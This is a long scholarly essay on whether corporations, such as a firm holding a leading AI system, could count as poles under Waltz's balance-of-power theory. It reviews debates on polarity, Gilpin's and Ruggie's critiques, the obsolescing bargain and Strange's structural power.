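# Whether corporations can count as poles in balance-of-power theory

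## What a pole is and how poles are counted

Balance-of-power theory, in the study of international relations, explains war, alliance and peace largely by how many states are in the top rank of power and how other states respond to them. Scholars call those top-ranked states poles. Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist behind the theory's best-known version, counted only states. If a single company held the most powerful technology in the world, such as an AI system well ahead of anything a government or rival firm could build, it might be a power in the same sense as the United States and China. Or it might only add to the strength of the state where it is headquartered, as a shipyard or an arms maker does. The two answers lead to different expectations about who would resist whom, and choosing between them requires a careful account of what a pole is.

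### Anarchy, self-help and balancing

Waltz set out his theory, now called neorealism, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). It starts from anarchy, by which he means the absence of any authority above states rather than disorder. An anarchic world can be calm for decades. A person who is robbed can call the police, but nobody has both the duty and the power to help an invaded state. Each state therefore has to protect itself, which Waltz calls self-help. This is true even if no state is aggressive, because states cannot be sure of one another. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz argued that this uncertainty would remain even if every state became a democracy.

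In Waltz's account, the structure of the international system includes anarchy and the distribution of capabilities among the units, the actors whose interactions make up the system. Anarchy has been constant through modern history, so it cannot explain why one period differs from another. The distribution of capabilities does vary, and polarity is shorthand for it. A system with one pole is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with three or more is multipolar.

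Scholars want to count poles correctly because the number affects how states behave. States respond to a stronger state by balancing, either building up their own strength or forming alliances to offset it. Waltz wrote that states rely on both methods when there are more than two great powers, and that they easily misjudge how strong or loyal a coalition is. When there are only two, each mainly has the other to watch. The political scientist Barry Posen thinks they watch each other too closely, and has called bipolarity "a system of chronic overreaction". Scholars disagree about whether a single pole's dominance keeps the peace or tempts it to use force against small countries.

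In the 1979 book, Waltz said that balance-of-power politics requires only that the order be anarchic and that its units wish to survive. Nobody has to want a balance or believe in one. Balances form because units that neglect their safety suffer for it, and the others notice. Neither condition mentions states, so taken alone, the two would admit any actor that met them. Waltz had separate reasons for leaving firms out, which rest on his view that states set the terms on which everyone else operates.

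Waltz distinguished changes *in* the system from changes *of* it, and he counted better transport, communications and weapons as changes in the system. He considered nuclear weapons the greatest such change in modern history, perhaps in all of history, but held that they did not end anarchy or self-help. By the same reasoning, a new technology, however powerful, would not abolish the balance of power, but it could change who the poles are, depending on who holds the technology and what else they have.

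### What goes into the rank of a pole

The "what else" is a list. In the seventh chapter of *Theory of International Politics* Waltz ranks states by:

- the size of their population and territory
- their resources
- their economic capability
- their military strength
- their political stability and competence

A state's rank depends on all of these capabilities together. Excelling at one does not put a state in the first rank, because a state in a self-help system has to use its capabilities in combination, and a gap in one weakens the rest.

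Postwar Japan illustrates the rule. In *Back to Bipolarity*, the political scientist Jennifer Lind (2024) puts Japan's economic power in 1980 at 32 percent of the American level, about twice what the typical great power of the past two centuries had. Her measure combines the size of an economy with its wealth per head. Japan's military spending was 6 percent of the American level, and nobody counted it as a pole of the Cold War. Nuclear weapons are the nearest precedent for a single overwhelming technology, and Lind notes that they are not enough to make a country a great power either. North Korea, for example, has nuclear weapons but is not a great power.

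So a company with one extraordinary asset has a weak initial case for being a pole under Waltz's rule. The best argument for counting it would be that this asset, unlike earlier ones, could be converted into all the others: money, weapons and competent administration. That is a claim about the technology, and the rule neither supports nor excludes it.

### The disputed count of states

Waltz thought that how many great powers a period had was an empirical question that common sense could settle. Common sense more or less settled it for the Cold War but has not for the present. Even people who count only states disagree enough to affect what standard a company can be expected to meet to count as a pole.

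In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) argue that the United States has become less dominant over two decades but is still safely the most powerful state. They call the present arrangement "partial unipolarity" to distinguish it from the total unipolarity that followed the Soviet collapse. They judge this by the size of the American lead in military, economic and technological resources. They defend this standard as faithful to Waltz, whose insight, as they read him, was that politics changes with the number of "roughly comparable states at the top".

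Joshua Shifrinson, replying in *The End of the American Era* (2023), called rough parity a strange way to count poles. Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union were all much weaker than the strongest state of their day, but historians treat them as poles. They were strong enough to affect the calculations of other leading states in peacetime and to make a good showing against them in war. Shifrinson also argued that a pole does not need the best technology, only "good enough" technology in sufficient quantity. Russia and Austria-Hungary were backward in 1914 but still central to European politics.

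Lind tried to replace these disputed adjectives with a number. She took a list of great powers from 1820 to 1990 on which historians and political scientists broadly agree, and compared each country, decade by decade, with the leading state of its time. She then checked which common statistics distinguished the listed countries from the rest. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year, did this well, as did military spending and GDP multiplied by GDP per head. GDP per head alone did not, because many rich countries are not great powers. The table shows her results, all as percentages of the leading state's level, beside her figures for the Soviet Union at its height and for China today.

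| Measure | Middle half of past great powers | Median | Soviet Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 17–45 | 27 | 44 | 130 |
| GDP × GDP per head | 8–28 | 15 | 16 | 36 |
| Military spending | 23–105 | 48 | 100 | 32 |

By these numbers, a state can be a pole while far from equal to the leader. The typical great power had about a quarter of the leader's GDP and half its military budget. China meets both thresholds, and no third country does. Japan and Germany have large enough economies but not large enough militaries, while India and Russia are near the economic threshold but far below the military one. Lind (2025) restated this conclusion for a general audience in *The Multipolar Mirage*, arguing that the world has two great powers and that the growing weight of countries such as Brazil, Turkey and Saudi Arabia does not make it multipolar.

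The method is a real improvement on assertion, but its medians are probably too low to show how strong a pole has to be in Waltz's sense. For 1950 to 1990, her list of great powers includes four weaker states that Waltz did not count as poles: France, Britain, West Germany and China. The choice of statistic also matters. China's 130 percent comes from a GDP figure adjusted for lower Chinese prices; at market exchange rates, its economy is second to the American one. Brooks and Wohlforth presumably use market rates when they write that the United States has the world's biggest economy.

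*Brooks and Wohlforth Reply* (2023) contains their strongest argument against a low bar for poles. If a pole is any state that affects the plans of leading powers and fights well, then Ukraine qualifies, Iran and North Korea have qualified since the 1990s, and even the Cold War was multipolar. Multipolarity would then be a constant, so it could not explain change. This seems right as a warning about definitions, but it applies less to Lind than to Shifrinson, because her thresholds exclude most countries.

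In an article that the *Journal of Regional Security* accepted in May 2025, Peter Toft wrote that the end of unipolarity is still hotly debated, but that a transformation is most likely under way. Being weaker than the United States is a poor reason to deny that a company is a pole, since on two of the three accounts above, most historical poles were also weaker than the leader. But even the most lenient account requires a pole to perform well in war.

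In the same exchange, Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international relations and former State Department official, proposed the European Union as a pole, citing its US-sized economy and its members' armed forces. Brooks and Wohlforth agree that the EU is a major force in trade and regulation but deny that it is a pole, because it has no unified defence under a body that can decide quickly and its members disagree about what threatens them. They write that poles can mobilise resources "at all times to act in all areas". A large company has the single command that the EU lacks, but it has no army and usually has little reach outside its own line of business.

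### Influence, structural power and being a pole

Much of the writing on powerful companies runs together three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a firm has influence, meaning that it sometimes gets governments to do what it wants. A chipmaker has influence, for example, if its chief executive persuades a government to loosen an export rule. Hardly anyone disputes that firms have influence, but this has little bearing on polarity. Bilahari Kausikan, a retired Singaporean diplomat who also answered Brooks and Wohlforth, would count any state with global influence as a pole. Brooks and Wohlforth replied that this definition makes every system multipolar, an objection that would be stronger if companies were counted too.

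A stronger claim is that a firm has structural power, the power to shape the rules and options within which others act. A company that runs a payment network used by most banks may never ask a government for anything, but the way it built the network makes some choices easy for governments and banks and others nearly impossible. A count of poles can miss this kind of power altogether. That is a fair criticism of the count, but it does not show that the company is a pole. Polarity can leave out a great deal, as Brooks and Wohlforth think it does, and still measure something definite.

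The claim that a firm is a pole is much more demanding. It means that the firm is a unit of the international system, dealing with states as they deal with one another, and that its combined capabilities put it among the strongest units, so that the others must plan around it. Belgium meets the first condition but not the second. Popular comparisons of big companies with small countries are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, because almost no country is a pole either. Comparing a company's market value with a country's GDP is even worse, because market value is a price for all the profits investors expect in future, while GDP is one year's output.

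### Four questions for a candidate

One can derive four questions for testing companies from Waltz's work, though he never wrote such a test himself. The first two come from his conditions for balance-of-power politics, the third from his rule about rank, and the last from the behaviour his theory predicts.

1. Is the candidate independent of any authority that can compel it?
2. Can it protect itself by its own means?
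3. Are its combined capabilities of the first rank?
4. Do others balance against it?

The independence criterion follows from the requirement of anarchy. If a government can lawfully order a company to hand over its technology and can enforce the order, it has authority over the company and can draw on the company's strength. Pressure alone does not establish authority. Strong states bully weak ones all the time, and the weak ones remain units. A company's independence therefore depends on whether its home state has authority over it. The home state is the one under whose law the company is incorporated and where its leadership and main assets are located.

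The requirement of self-protection follows from the wish to survive under self-help, and it is where existing definitions of a great power are most demanding. Jack Levy, whose work on great-power wars Lind cites, expects a great power to be relatively self-sufficient in security. John Mearsheimer, a neorealist of the generation after Waltz, uses the test of whether a state could put up a serious fight in an all-out conventional war against the strongest state. A candidate that cannot protect itself may still be a unit in the system, as many countries that depend on an ally's protection are, but it would find it hard to claim the first rank. A company that relies on its home state's police, courts and armed forces also depends on the same authority that can compel it.

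The dispute over today's poles leaves the most room for disagreement about how high an actor must rank to count as a pole. A defender of corporate poles can use Lind's low thresholds instead of the near-parity of Brooks and Wohlforth, and some history supports this choice. But if she drops the requirement that capabilities count together, she is no longer using Waltz's idea of a pole.

Balancing against an actor is evidence that the actor is a pole, but it isn't part of the definition. Brooks and Wohlforth took the weakness of balancing against the United States as a sign of unipolarity. Shifrinson answered that what matters is whether balancing occurs, not how intense it is, and he pointed to Washington's efforts to enlist India and Japan against China. The absence of balancing is even harder to interpret, since Wohlforth has also argued that a sufficiently dominant state deters others from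 trying. When a company is involved, it can also be unclear whether the balancing is aimed at the company or at a state. Lind reports that in 2025 the Trump administration signalled to Panama that the United States would take military action if Chinese firms were left in control of strategic infrastructure at the canal. Lind counts this as a move against China, even though firms held the infrastructure.

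## The case for counting only states

Lind classed the Panama dispute as a move against China, although firms held the infrastructure. She was following the convention of counting only states, which Waltz had defended in the fifth chapter of *Theory of International Politics*. By the 1970s, oil companies, banks and carmakers operated in dozens of countries, and a growing group of scholars argued that a picture of world politics with only states in it was out of date. Waltz accepted most of their facts but disputed what they concluded from them.

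### Why Waltz treated states as the major actors

Waltz conceded that states are not and never have been the only international actors, but he defined a system's structure only by its major actors. He treated the dealings of all other actors, including most cross-border business, as processes within that structure. Multinational companies could therefore grow in number or wealth without changing the structure, unless they came to rank with the major actors.

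Waltz counted only states as poles mainly because they set the terms on which everyone else operates, partly by legislating and partly by letting informal rules develop. States may leave companies alone for decades, but in a crisis they rewrite the rules and the companies have to adapt. Waltz was struck by how often even weak states could obstruct powerful corporations. Venezuela, which was not a great power, is a good example from the period. In 1976 its government took over the oil industry from companies that included subsidiaries of Exxon and Shell.

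Waltz's claim is about who ultimately sets the rules, so evidence that companies usually get what they want from governments does not count against it. A counterexample would have to show a state seriously trying to impose new rules on a company and failing because of the company's own strength. If the company escaped because another state protected it, Waltz's claim would still hold.

Waltz also argued that few states die, while many firms do. He asked readers which names would still be around in a century: the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Egypt, Thailand and Uganda, or Ford, IBM, Shell, Unilever and the tractor maker Massey-Ferguson. He would bet on the states, perhaps even on Uganda. The Soviet Union was gone twelve years later, while Ford, IBM and Shell are still in business. This comparison is a little unfair to Waltz, who was talking about death rates and had picked unusually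 sturdy firms. Still, the Soviet Union was one of the two poles of its day, so a pole can be short-lived. The low death rate of states is a good reason to build a theory of recurring patterns around them, but a poor reason to deny that a particular company ranks with them in a particular decade.

Waltz's argument about specialisation is less famous and probably stronger. Ruggie (1983) sets it out clearly in *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, a long critical review of Waltz's book. Within a country, people and firms can safely specialise because an authority regulates the dependence that results. No such authority exists between states, so depending on others makes a state vulnerable, and each state tries to perform the same basic tasks for itself. That is why Waltz called states functionally alike, however much they differ in strength.

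Companies take the form they do because they operate inside states. An AI developer, for example, specializes in one thing, buys its chips and electricity, and relies on a state's courts and police. Without a state, it would need its own guards and its own way of enforcing contracts. Waltz also expected units to copy what worked for their most successful rivals or else "fall by the wayside". On this argument, a company could survive under anarchy and become a pole only by coming to resemble a state.

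Waltz was equally unimpressed by the growth of international production. He argued that great powers had depended more on foreign trade and investment before the First World War than they did in the 1970s, since very large countries do most of their business at home. Ruggie thought Waltz could also have said that trade within a single industry, such as cars for cars, ties firms together but leaves states less dependent than the same amount of trade between different industries would. But Ruggie objected that Waltz used the number of great powers to explain how interdependent the whole system was, and then measured interdependence by looking only at the great powers. Total trade figures can also miss corporate power, because a country can do nine-tenths of its business at home and still depend on one foreign company for something it cannot replace.

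### Gilpin on what multinationals owed to American power

Robert Gilpin, another leading realist, supplied much of the history needed to support Waltz's claim about rules. In *U.S. Power and the Multinational Corporation* (1975) he disputed the idea that companies had put "sovereignty at bay", a phrase from the title of a 1971 book by the economist Raymond Vernon. Gilpin argued that American companies spread across the world after 1945 because the strongest state found their expansion useful and created the conditions for it.

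The American alliance system helped American companies expand abroad. The United States protected western Europe and Japan against the Soviet Union. Because other countries were willing to hold dollars as reserves, American companies could use dollars to buy foreign factories. European governments needed American troops, so they tolerated the flow of dollars and let American subsidiaries operate inside the Common Market's tariff wall. The profits that companies sent home in turn helped pay for the American military presence abroad. Gilpin saw a parallel in the nineteenth century, when British naval and financial power made the world safe for British investors, though they mostly bought foreign securities rather than running foreign subsidiaries.

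If Gilpin is right, some of what looks like corporate power is borrowed from states, as in Chile. In his 2000 article, Waltz cites the American campaign against the elected government of Salvador Allende as an instance of a powerful state getting its way without the open use of force. ITT, the American company that owned much of Chile's telephone system, had also wanted Allende stopped, but it needed Washington's means to do it and had offered the CIA money for the purpose.

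Gilpin also expected American decline to make life harder for multinationals. They kept spreading for decades after 1975, which seems to count against his prediction, but this is an imperfect test because the United States ended the century as the only superpower. A more serious problem is that how something arose does not settle what it is now. France helped the United States win independence, yet nobody concludes from this that the United States is not a unit of the international system. Gilpin's argument applies to a present-day company only so far as the company would still lose its markets, property or safety without its home state's support.

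### What the market analogy proves

Waltz took his idea of structure from microeconomics. Economists classify a market by the number of significant firms in it, and they expect a duopoly to behave differently from a market with many firms, regardless of who runs the firms. Waltz applied the same method to world politics: "Market structure is defined by counting firms; international-political structure, by counting states."

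Waltz's critics said that states were too porous, too entangled with companies and too little in control of their surroundings to serve as units. Waltz found this ironic because several of the critics were economists or thought like them, and economists treat firms as units even though all of these complaints apply more strongly to firms. Firms merge, buy one another up and struggle to control their markets, and governments, which he called "nonfirm" actors, constantly regulate them.

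Waltz's analogy between states and firms is a good answer to anyone who thinks a unit has to be sealed off and self-sufficient, but it has a consequence he did not draw. A government can fine, break up or nationalise the companies in a market, and it is usually more powerful than any of them. Economists still leave it out when they count firms, because they are counting the actors whose decisions about price and output produce the results they want to explain. If counting states works the same way, power does not determine which actors are counted, and a company stronger than the United States would be left out. Yet Waltz's opening claim was that structures are defined by their *major* actors, and by that criterion a strong enough company would have to be included. The two arguments agree about ordinary companies but conflict over a company as powerful as the leading states, which is the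 only kind that might count as a pole.

Economists count a company from another industry as a competitor once it starts selling the same product. By analogy, a corporation would count as a unit in balance-of-power theory once it began to do for itself what states do under anarchy, above all provide its own security. It would be a pole only if it were also strong enough. Waltz did not put it this way, but the argument fits his theory and explains why independence and self-protection come before rank among the four questions.

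### A definition or a fact that could change

The rule may mean that states are the units by definition, in which case no discovery about companies could matter, or that states are the units because nothing else in fact compares with them.

Ruggie wrote that Waltz offered empirical arguments for treating states as the units, but that the conclusion follows from Waltz's premises anyway. If nobody has legitimate authority over the whole system, its major units must be the bodies with final control over force, and those are states. This is the best case for counting only states by definition, but it still relies on an empirical premise. Ruggie called states the "existing repositories" of that control. The definition covers any body that has final control over force, and it takes observation to establish that only states do.

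Waltz's wording favours the factual reading. He wrote that a theory that denies the central role of states will be needed only if nonstate actors reach the point of "rivaling or surpassing the great powers, not just a few of the minor ones", and added that they showed no sign of doing so. He would have had no reason to set this threshold if his definitions made it impossible to reach. The economist Charles Kindleberger had written in 1969 that the nation-state was nearly finished as an economic unit, and Waltz conceded that if Kindleberger were right, one would have to redefine the structure of international politics. In 2000 he wrote that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it assumes have changed.

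Other realists are more flexible still. Keohane, in *Realism, Neorealism and the Study of World Politics*, the introduction to a 1986 volume of debate about Waltz, lists the assumptions realists have shared since Thucydides. The first is that "states (or city-states)" are the key units of action. He includes city-states because Athens and Sparta were not modern states. He also warns against applying such assumptions as an engineer applies Newton's laws, without asking where they hold, because world politics changes and a proposition that was well tested in one period may fail in the next. Gilpin, in *The Richness of the Tradition of Political Realism* (1984), takes the basic unit to be the conflict group, which was a tribe, a city or an empire before it was a nation-state. Laksmana, in *Realism and Non-State Actors Revisited*, thinks realists can account for nonstate actors without overhauling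 their theory, as long as states remain a significant unit of group conflict, even if they are no longer the most dominant.

Under the definitional reading, a very powerful company could never be a pole. Analysts would credit its strength to whichever state controlled it, and if no state did, they would have to treat it as something outside the theory, like an epidemic. Even if the company were dictating terms to every state, the count of states would still be correct, but no longer useful. Under the factual reading, the company could in principle qualify as a pole, and analysts would have to look at what it can do.

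The factual reading seems the better account of what Waltz wrote, but it may help a company less than it appears to. If "rivaling" the great powers means rivaling them on his list of capabilities, that list begins with population and territory, where a company scores close to zero. A defender of corporate poles would have to show that a company could obtain in some other way what population and territory give a great power, presumably soldiers, taxes and the ability to absorb an attack.

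In this passage, Waltz was describing when scholars would need a theory that denies the central role of states. A world with two great powers, one company of equal rank and nearly two hundred other states would not obviously need such a theory, since states would still be central to it. Waltz did not discuss whether the company should then count as a pole, though nothing in his two conditions for balance-of-power politics would exclude it.

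### Rich countries without great armies

Waltz had already encountered the argument that one outstanding strength might be enough for great-power status. In 1973 Henry Kissinger, then the American secretary of state, said that the elements of power no longer went together. An economic giant could now be militarily weak, he said, and a country could have political influence without economic or military strength. On that view it was easy to count China, Japan and western Europe as great powers alongside the United States and the Soviet Union.

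Waltz replied that people who count this way credit each candidate with its strengths and overlook what it lacks. China had a large population, Japan had a strong economy, and western Europe had nearly everything except a common government. He meant to prevent this mistake with his rule that a state's capabilities must be counted together. States use economic means for military ends and military means for economic ones, and if a state has to rely on others for either, they may attach conditions.

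Japan is the most instructive of these cases because the gap between its wealth and its military strength lasted so long. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), Waltz called a country's choice not to become a great power "a structural anomaly" that would be hard to sustain, and he thought Japan would come under strong pressure to acquire nuclear weapons. More than thirty years later, Japan has no nuclear weapons and still relies on American protection.

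Japan's history supports Waltz's rule but counts against his forecast. Decades of wealth did not make Japan a pole, and the wealth did not turn into military power by itself. That would have taken a political decision, which the American security guarantee allowed Japan to put off. A company would find it harder to turn wealth into military power, because it lacks the territory, taxpayers and armed forces that Japan could build on and would need its home state's permission for most of the steps, starting with weapons. However, Japan's wealth was large but of an ordinary kind, so its history is weaker evidence about a company with an asset that no state could match or buy.

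Waltz described a related difficulty when he considered whether an international agency could manage the world's common problems. As Ruggie summarises the argument, the agency would need the means to control and protect its member states, and only those states could provide those means. The more powerful the agency became, the harder the states would struggle to control it. The same reasoning applies to a company that depends on states for protection, because governments have more reason to try to take charge of it as its technology grows more valuable.

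### Ruggie's objection and Waltz's reply

The factual reading still leaves open what could turn another kind of body into a unit, and Ruggie argued that Waltz had no way to answer this. His example was the shift from medieval to modern Europe. Waltz counted the medieval order as an anarchy, and neither pope nor emperor governed all of it. Modern Europe was also an anarchy, so the ordering principle had not changed, and Ruggie thought it nonsensical to attribute the difference to the distribution of power. Waltz's scheme therefore did not capture the largest change in international politics in a thousand years.

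The way authority was divided had changed. A medieval lord held land conditionally, and the right to govern its inhabitants belonged to him personally. Several people could have claims to the same estate. Ruggie borrows an example from the historian Joseph Strayer, who imagined a king of France sending letters on the same day to the count of Flanders, who is his vassal; the count of Luxembourg, a prince of the Holy Roman Empire who draws a pension from the French crown; and the king of Sicily, who rules a sovereign state and is also a prince of the French royal house. These letters would be hard to sort into domestic and foreign business. Modern sovereignty replaced such overlapping claims with exclusive territories, and Ruggie compares it to private property, which is essentially a right to keep others out.

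Waltz's definition of a political structure has three parts: the principle that orders the units, the differentiation of the units, and the distribution of capabilities among them. He dropped differentiation when he turned to international politics because he thought states all perform the same tasks. Ruggie thought Waltz had misunderstood the term. Waltz took it to mean the ways in which units differ, whereas Ruggie took it to mean the basis on which they are separate. In Ruggie's sense, differentiation belongs in the definition, and it can change.

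Ruggie also thought that Waltz had left out a cause of change, and that his model allowed for the reproduction of a system but not for its transformation. The sociologist Émile Durkheim, on whose work Waltz drew, held that societies change as their dynamic density grows, meaning the volume, speed and variety of their internal transactions. Waltz treated such things as processes that the structure shapes but that do not affect it. Ruggie answered that population growth and widening markets had helped to remake property rights and the state in early modern Europe, and suggested that similar pressure might lie behind any future transformation.

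If a company exercised real authority over people in many countries, alongside their governments, the result might resemble the overlapping jurisdictions of medieval Europe more than the rise of a new great power. Counting poles cannot capture such a change, because the number could stay at two even as it became less and less informative.

In 1983 Ruggie agreed with Waltz that the system of states has priority as long as anarchy lasts, and he gave a better argument for this view than Waltz had. He was answering scholars who held that sovereignty was losing its relevance because outside forces increasingly constrained governments. Ruggie pointed out that governments routinely interfere with private property, yet nobody concludes that ownership has lost its meaning, since it still affects when and how they interfere. In the same way, a company that limits what a government can do has not taken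 over any of that government's sovereignty.

Ruggie's account also makes it harder for a company to claim independence. Waltz had written that a sovereign state "decides for itself how it will cope with its internal and external problems", a test that a rich company with timid regulators might pass. For Ruggie, sovereignty is a relation in which each unit accepts that the others have their own domains. A company would therefore need states to accept that there was some area in which they had no right to give it orders.

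Waltz (1986), in *Reflections on Theory of International Politics*, replied to Ruggie that a theory of structure is supposed to explain only a few big and important things. Structures "shape and shove" the units without determining what they do. Transformations begin in the units, while the structure tends to preserve the system's form by rewarding some kinds of behaviour and punishing others. He thought Ruggie's additions would add facts about the units to the idea of structure, which is useful because it leaves them out.

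I think this succeeds as a defence of the theory's account of why balancing recurs, but it is less help to someone who wants to rule companies out. If changes in the kind of unit start with the units themselves, we cannot infer from a theory of structure that states will keep their place. Waltz's confidence that they would keep it for a long time has to rest on his observations that states outlive firms, that they rewrite the rules when it matters, and that no nonstate actor rivals the great powers. He made those observations in 1979, about oil companies and carmakers, so anyone relying on them now has to check them against different firms. Ruggie returned to corporate power in a 2018 article.

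## The case that firms hold power which a count of poles misses

Ruggie's later work on corporate power continued an argument that other scholars had begun around 1970. They thought firms often changed what happened between governments, so anyone who looked only at states would get some outcomes wrong. Waltz had these scholars in mind when he defended leaving nonstate actors out of his count, though they seldom claimed that a firm was a great power.

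### Transnational relations

Much of the vocabulary comes from Nye and Keohane's introduction to *Transnational Relations and World Politics* (1971). They defined transnational relations as "contacts, coalitions, and interactions across state boundaries" that the central foreign-policy bodies of governments do not control. Information, goods, money or people may cross the border, and at least one party must not be an agent of a government or of an intergovernmental body like the United Nations. They also included whatever a multinational does outside its home state, so a deal between Standard Oil of New Jersey and the French government counted as transnational even if all the talks took place in Paris, while IBM's sale of a computer in Des Moines did not.

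Most scholars of the time knew about such dealings but treated them as part of the environment in which states act, like geography. They assumed that these dealings affected international politics only through governments' foreign policies. Nye and Keohane replied that someone who knew every government's policies and capabilities might still fail to predict an outcome involving large firms or banks.

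They listed five effects that such a person would miss. Contact across borders changes people's attitudes, and it links interest groups in different countries. It can make a country so dependent on foreign money or technology that some policies become too damaging to consider. It gives some governments new ways to influence others. Finally, it produces organisations with foreign policies of their own, such as the oil companies whose actions almost certainly worsened Britain's dispute with Iran in 1951–53 and America's with Cuba in 1959–61.

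The fourth effect is hard to credit to firms, because a government can decide whether a firm sells what another state needs. In the mid-1960s, the United States tried to slow the development of France's nuclear forces by forbidding IBM's French subsidiary to sell certain computers to the French government.

Nye and Keohane made a better argument against Waltz's position eight years before his book appeared. Waltz relied on the observation that states prevail over companies when they are serious about it. But a government that expects a damaging fight with a firm may change its policy in advance to avoid it, so a list of confrontations would leave out the cases in which the firm was strongest. This is a good reason to distrust such lists, although the missing cases are hard to document because a law that nobody proposed leaves little trace. Governments also give way in advance to voters, unions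 and bond markets, so these concessions alone can't show that an actor is of the first rank.

Nye and Keohane also qualified the popular idea that governments were losing control. Before 1914 few governments tried to plan economic growth or full employment, so money moving across borders did not bother them much. Once they took on these goals, they came into conflict with banks and multinationals far more often. Some of what looked like growing corporate power arose because governments now wanted to control more than they could.

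### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), whose title Gilpin disputed, was more cautious than that title suggests. Vernon complained ten years later that almost every reader remembered the title and hardly anyone remembered the contents. According to *The realist adjusts the sails*, Eden's (2000) review of his work, Vernon saw firms and states as two legitimate systems that were useful to each other and bound to clash. A multinational seeks profit across many countries for its shareholders, while a government has wider aims, a fixed territory and citizens to answer to. The one basic inequality Vernon saw favoured the state, because companies get their legitimacy from the states in which they operate.

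His best-known idea is the obsolescing bargain, which explains why a company can be strong when it enters a country and weak a decade later. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, set out the logic, which is easiest to follow with a copper mine:

1. Before it invests, the company can take its money elsewhere, and the host country lacks the skills to work the deposit. The government offers generous terms.
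2. The company builds shafts, a smelter and a railway. It cannot move them, so the government can now threaten them.
3. The mine does better than anyone expected, and the profits go abroad. The government begins to think that it gave away too much.
4. Local engineers and firms learn the business, and the country needs the company less.
5. The government raises taxes, demands a share of the mine or takes it over.

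The model fits many of the nationalisations of the early 1970s, but even then some companies protected themselves. When Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott received nearly full compensation and its rival Anaconda received none. The political scientist Theodore Moran attributed the difference to alliances that Kennecott had built inside Chile and abroad. In Canada, foreign oil companies later defeated the government's National Energy Program by moving drilling rigs out of the country, cancelling investments and enlisting the US government. Canada is the better example of corporate strength because Kennecott still lost its mine, but the oil companies had a superpower helping them.

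The model has done poorly outside mining and oil. Factories are usually smaller and easier to move than mines, and a government can't easily copy the knowledge that makes them profitable. A country also keeps needing a company that keeps bringing in new technology. In Mexico's car industry, the opposite of what the model predicts happened. The government was strongest at the start, because foreign carmakers wanted access to Mexican buyers, and the carmakers gained strength as local suppliers and dealers came to depend on them. Eden and colleagues therefore proposed treating relations between firms and governments as repeated bargaining over many policies, in which neither side generally tends to weaken.

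These findings weaken Waltz's observation that even weak states could obstruct powerful corporations. For example, the model predicts that companies will lose in industries like Venezuelan oil. A company whose technology improves every year should hold out longer, because a government that seized today's version would still need the next one.

However, nearly all this evidence concerns host countries, where a multinational has a subsidiary. The home state has power over the headquarters, the senior staff and the company's legal existence, which are much harder to move than a drilling rig. Vernon himself worried about home states, and in 1981 he asked how governments would deal with having so many enterprises that served as "conduits through which other sovereigns exert their influence". On that description, a foreign multinational can endanger its host without having much power of its own.

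### Four structures and triangular diplomacy

A study of bargains can only detect power that somebody uses in a negotiation. Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, thought that structural power, which sets the conditions under which everyone negotiates, mattered more. In a passage that Gwynn, in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, quotes, she traced it to control over four things, which she compared to the sides of a transparent pyramid. The examples here are not hers:

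- Security. The United States protected western Europe during the Cold War, which gave it a say in European decisions on matters far removed from defence.
- Production. A carmaker that chooses between two countries for an engine plant decides which of them will have the jobs and learn the skills.
- Finance, or control over credit. One contributor to Nye and Keohane's collection estimated that some twenty banks could, for a short time, defeat the monetary policy of even a very powerful country.
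- Knowledge, which for Strange included beliefs and ideas. France could not get the computers it wanted in the 1960s because Americans controlled the technology.

Firms hold much of the power in the last three structures and very little in the first. How much this matters depends on how the structures affect one another. *Strangely inspired*, which argues for reviving Strange's framework in modified form, describes them as interacting. A company that controls important knowledge can attract credit and reorganise production. But interaction also helps states, because a government concerned about security can override decisions that a company would otherwise make for itself, as the IBM case shows.

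Strange's definition of structural power refers to structures within which "other states" have to operate, which suggests that she was thinking of a state as the holder. In the 1980s she used the idea largely to argue that reports of America's decline were exaggerated. A firm can also hold structural power, but the concept does not favour firms over states.

Strange gave firms a larger part in her account in the 1990s. *States, Firms and Diplomacy* (Strange, 1992) argued that scholars should study firms as actors in world politics. Production had become international, and companies could choose where to locate it, so governments had to compete for them. *Rival States, Rival Firms* (Strange, Stopford and Henley, 1991) had already described diplomacy as triangular: states still bargain with one another, but they also bargain with firms, and firms bargain among themselves.

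Suppose Malaysia negotiates lower tariffs with a neighbour, then offers an electronics company a tax holiday to build a factory that will export there. These two deals are the first two sides of the triangle. If the company then agrees to share a rival's factory in Thailand instead, that private agreement undermines both of Malaysia's deals. A historian who read only the records of talks between governments would have trouble explaining why the tariff agreement did Malaysia so little good.

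Stopford and Strange's book draws on the experience of more than fifty multinationals and a hundred investment projects in Brazil, Malaysia and Kenya. This is good evidence that firms bargain seriously with governments, but weaker evidence about polarity, because none of the three countries was a great power.

Their broader claim has held up less well. Stopford (2005) recalled in *Revisiting Rival States* their argument that competition for the means of creating wealth had overtaken control over territory as the main driver of diplomacy. That was a reasonable reading of the late 1980s, when governments once suspicious of multinationals were offering them generous incentives. It is hard to reconcile with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a war over territory that Russia has pursued at great economic cost.

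### Ruggie's second global institution

By the 2010s the argument had moved from single investments to supply chains. In *Multinationals as global institution* (2017), Ruggie complained that supporters of regulation and supporters of voluntary standards both lacked a basic political analysis of what a multinational is. He offered a short analysis of his own in a lecture at Columbia University in honour of Waltz, published as *The Balance of Global Public and Private Power* (2018).

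Ruggie accepted Waltz's point that trade and foreign investment had regained their earlier weight in national economies only in the 1960s and 1970s, but answered that a transformation began at that point. By 2018, roughly 80 percent of world trade, measured by gross exports, was linked to the production networks of multinationals. Much of it was parts and materials moving between companies already tied by ownership or contract. The iPhone, Ruggie's example, came from 785 suppliers in 31 countries. About one job in seven worldwide, and one in five in the G20 group of large economies, was related to a global supply chain. He said the multinational at the head of the chain often affected workers' labour rights more directly than their own government did.

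Ruggie concluded that a second global institution had developed alongside the system of states. Its authority comes from property rights and the private law of contracts, whereas the United Nations and the World Trade Organization derive theirs from the sovereignty of their members. It settles disputes through its own system of private arbitration, which is legally enforceable against states. But almost no law covers a multinational as a whole, because the law treats the parent company and each subsidiary as separate persons with limited liability.

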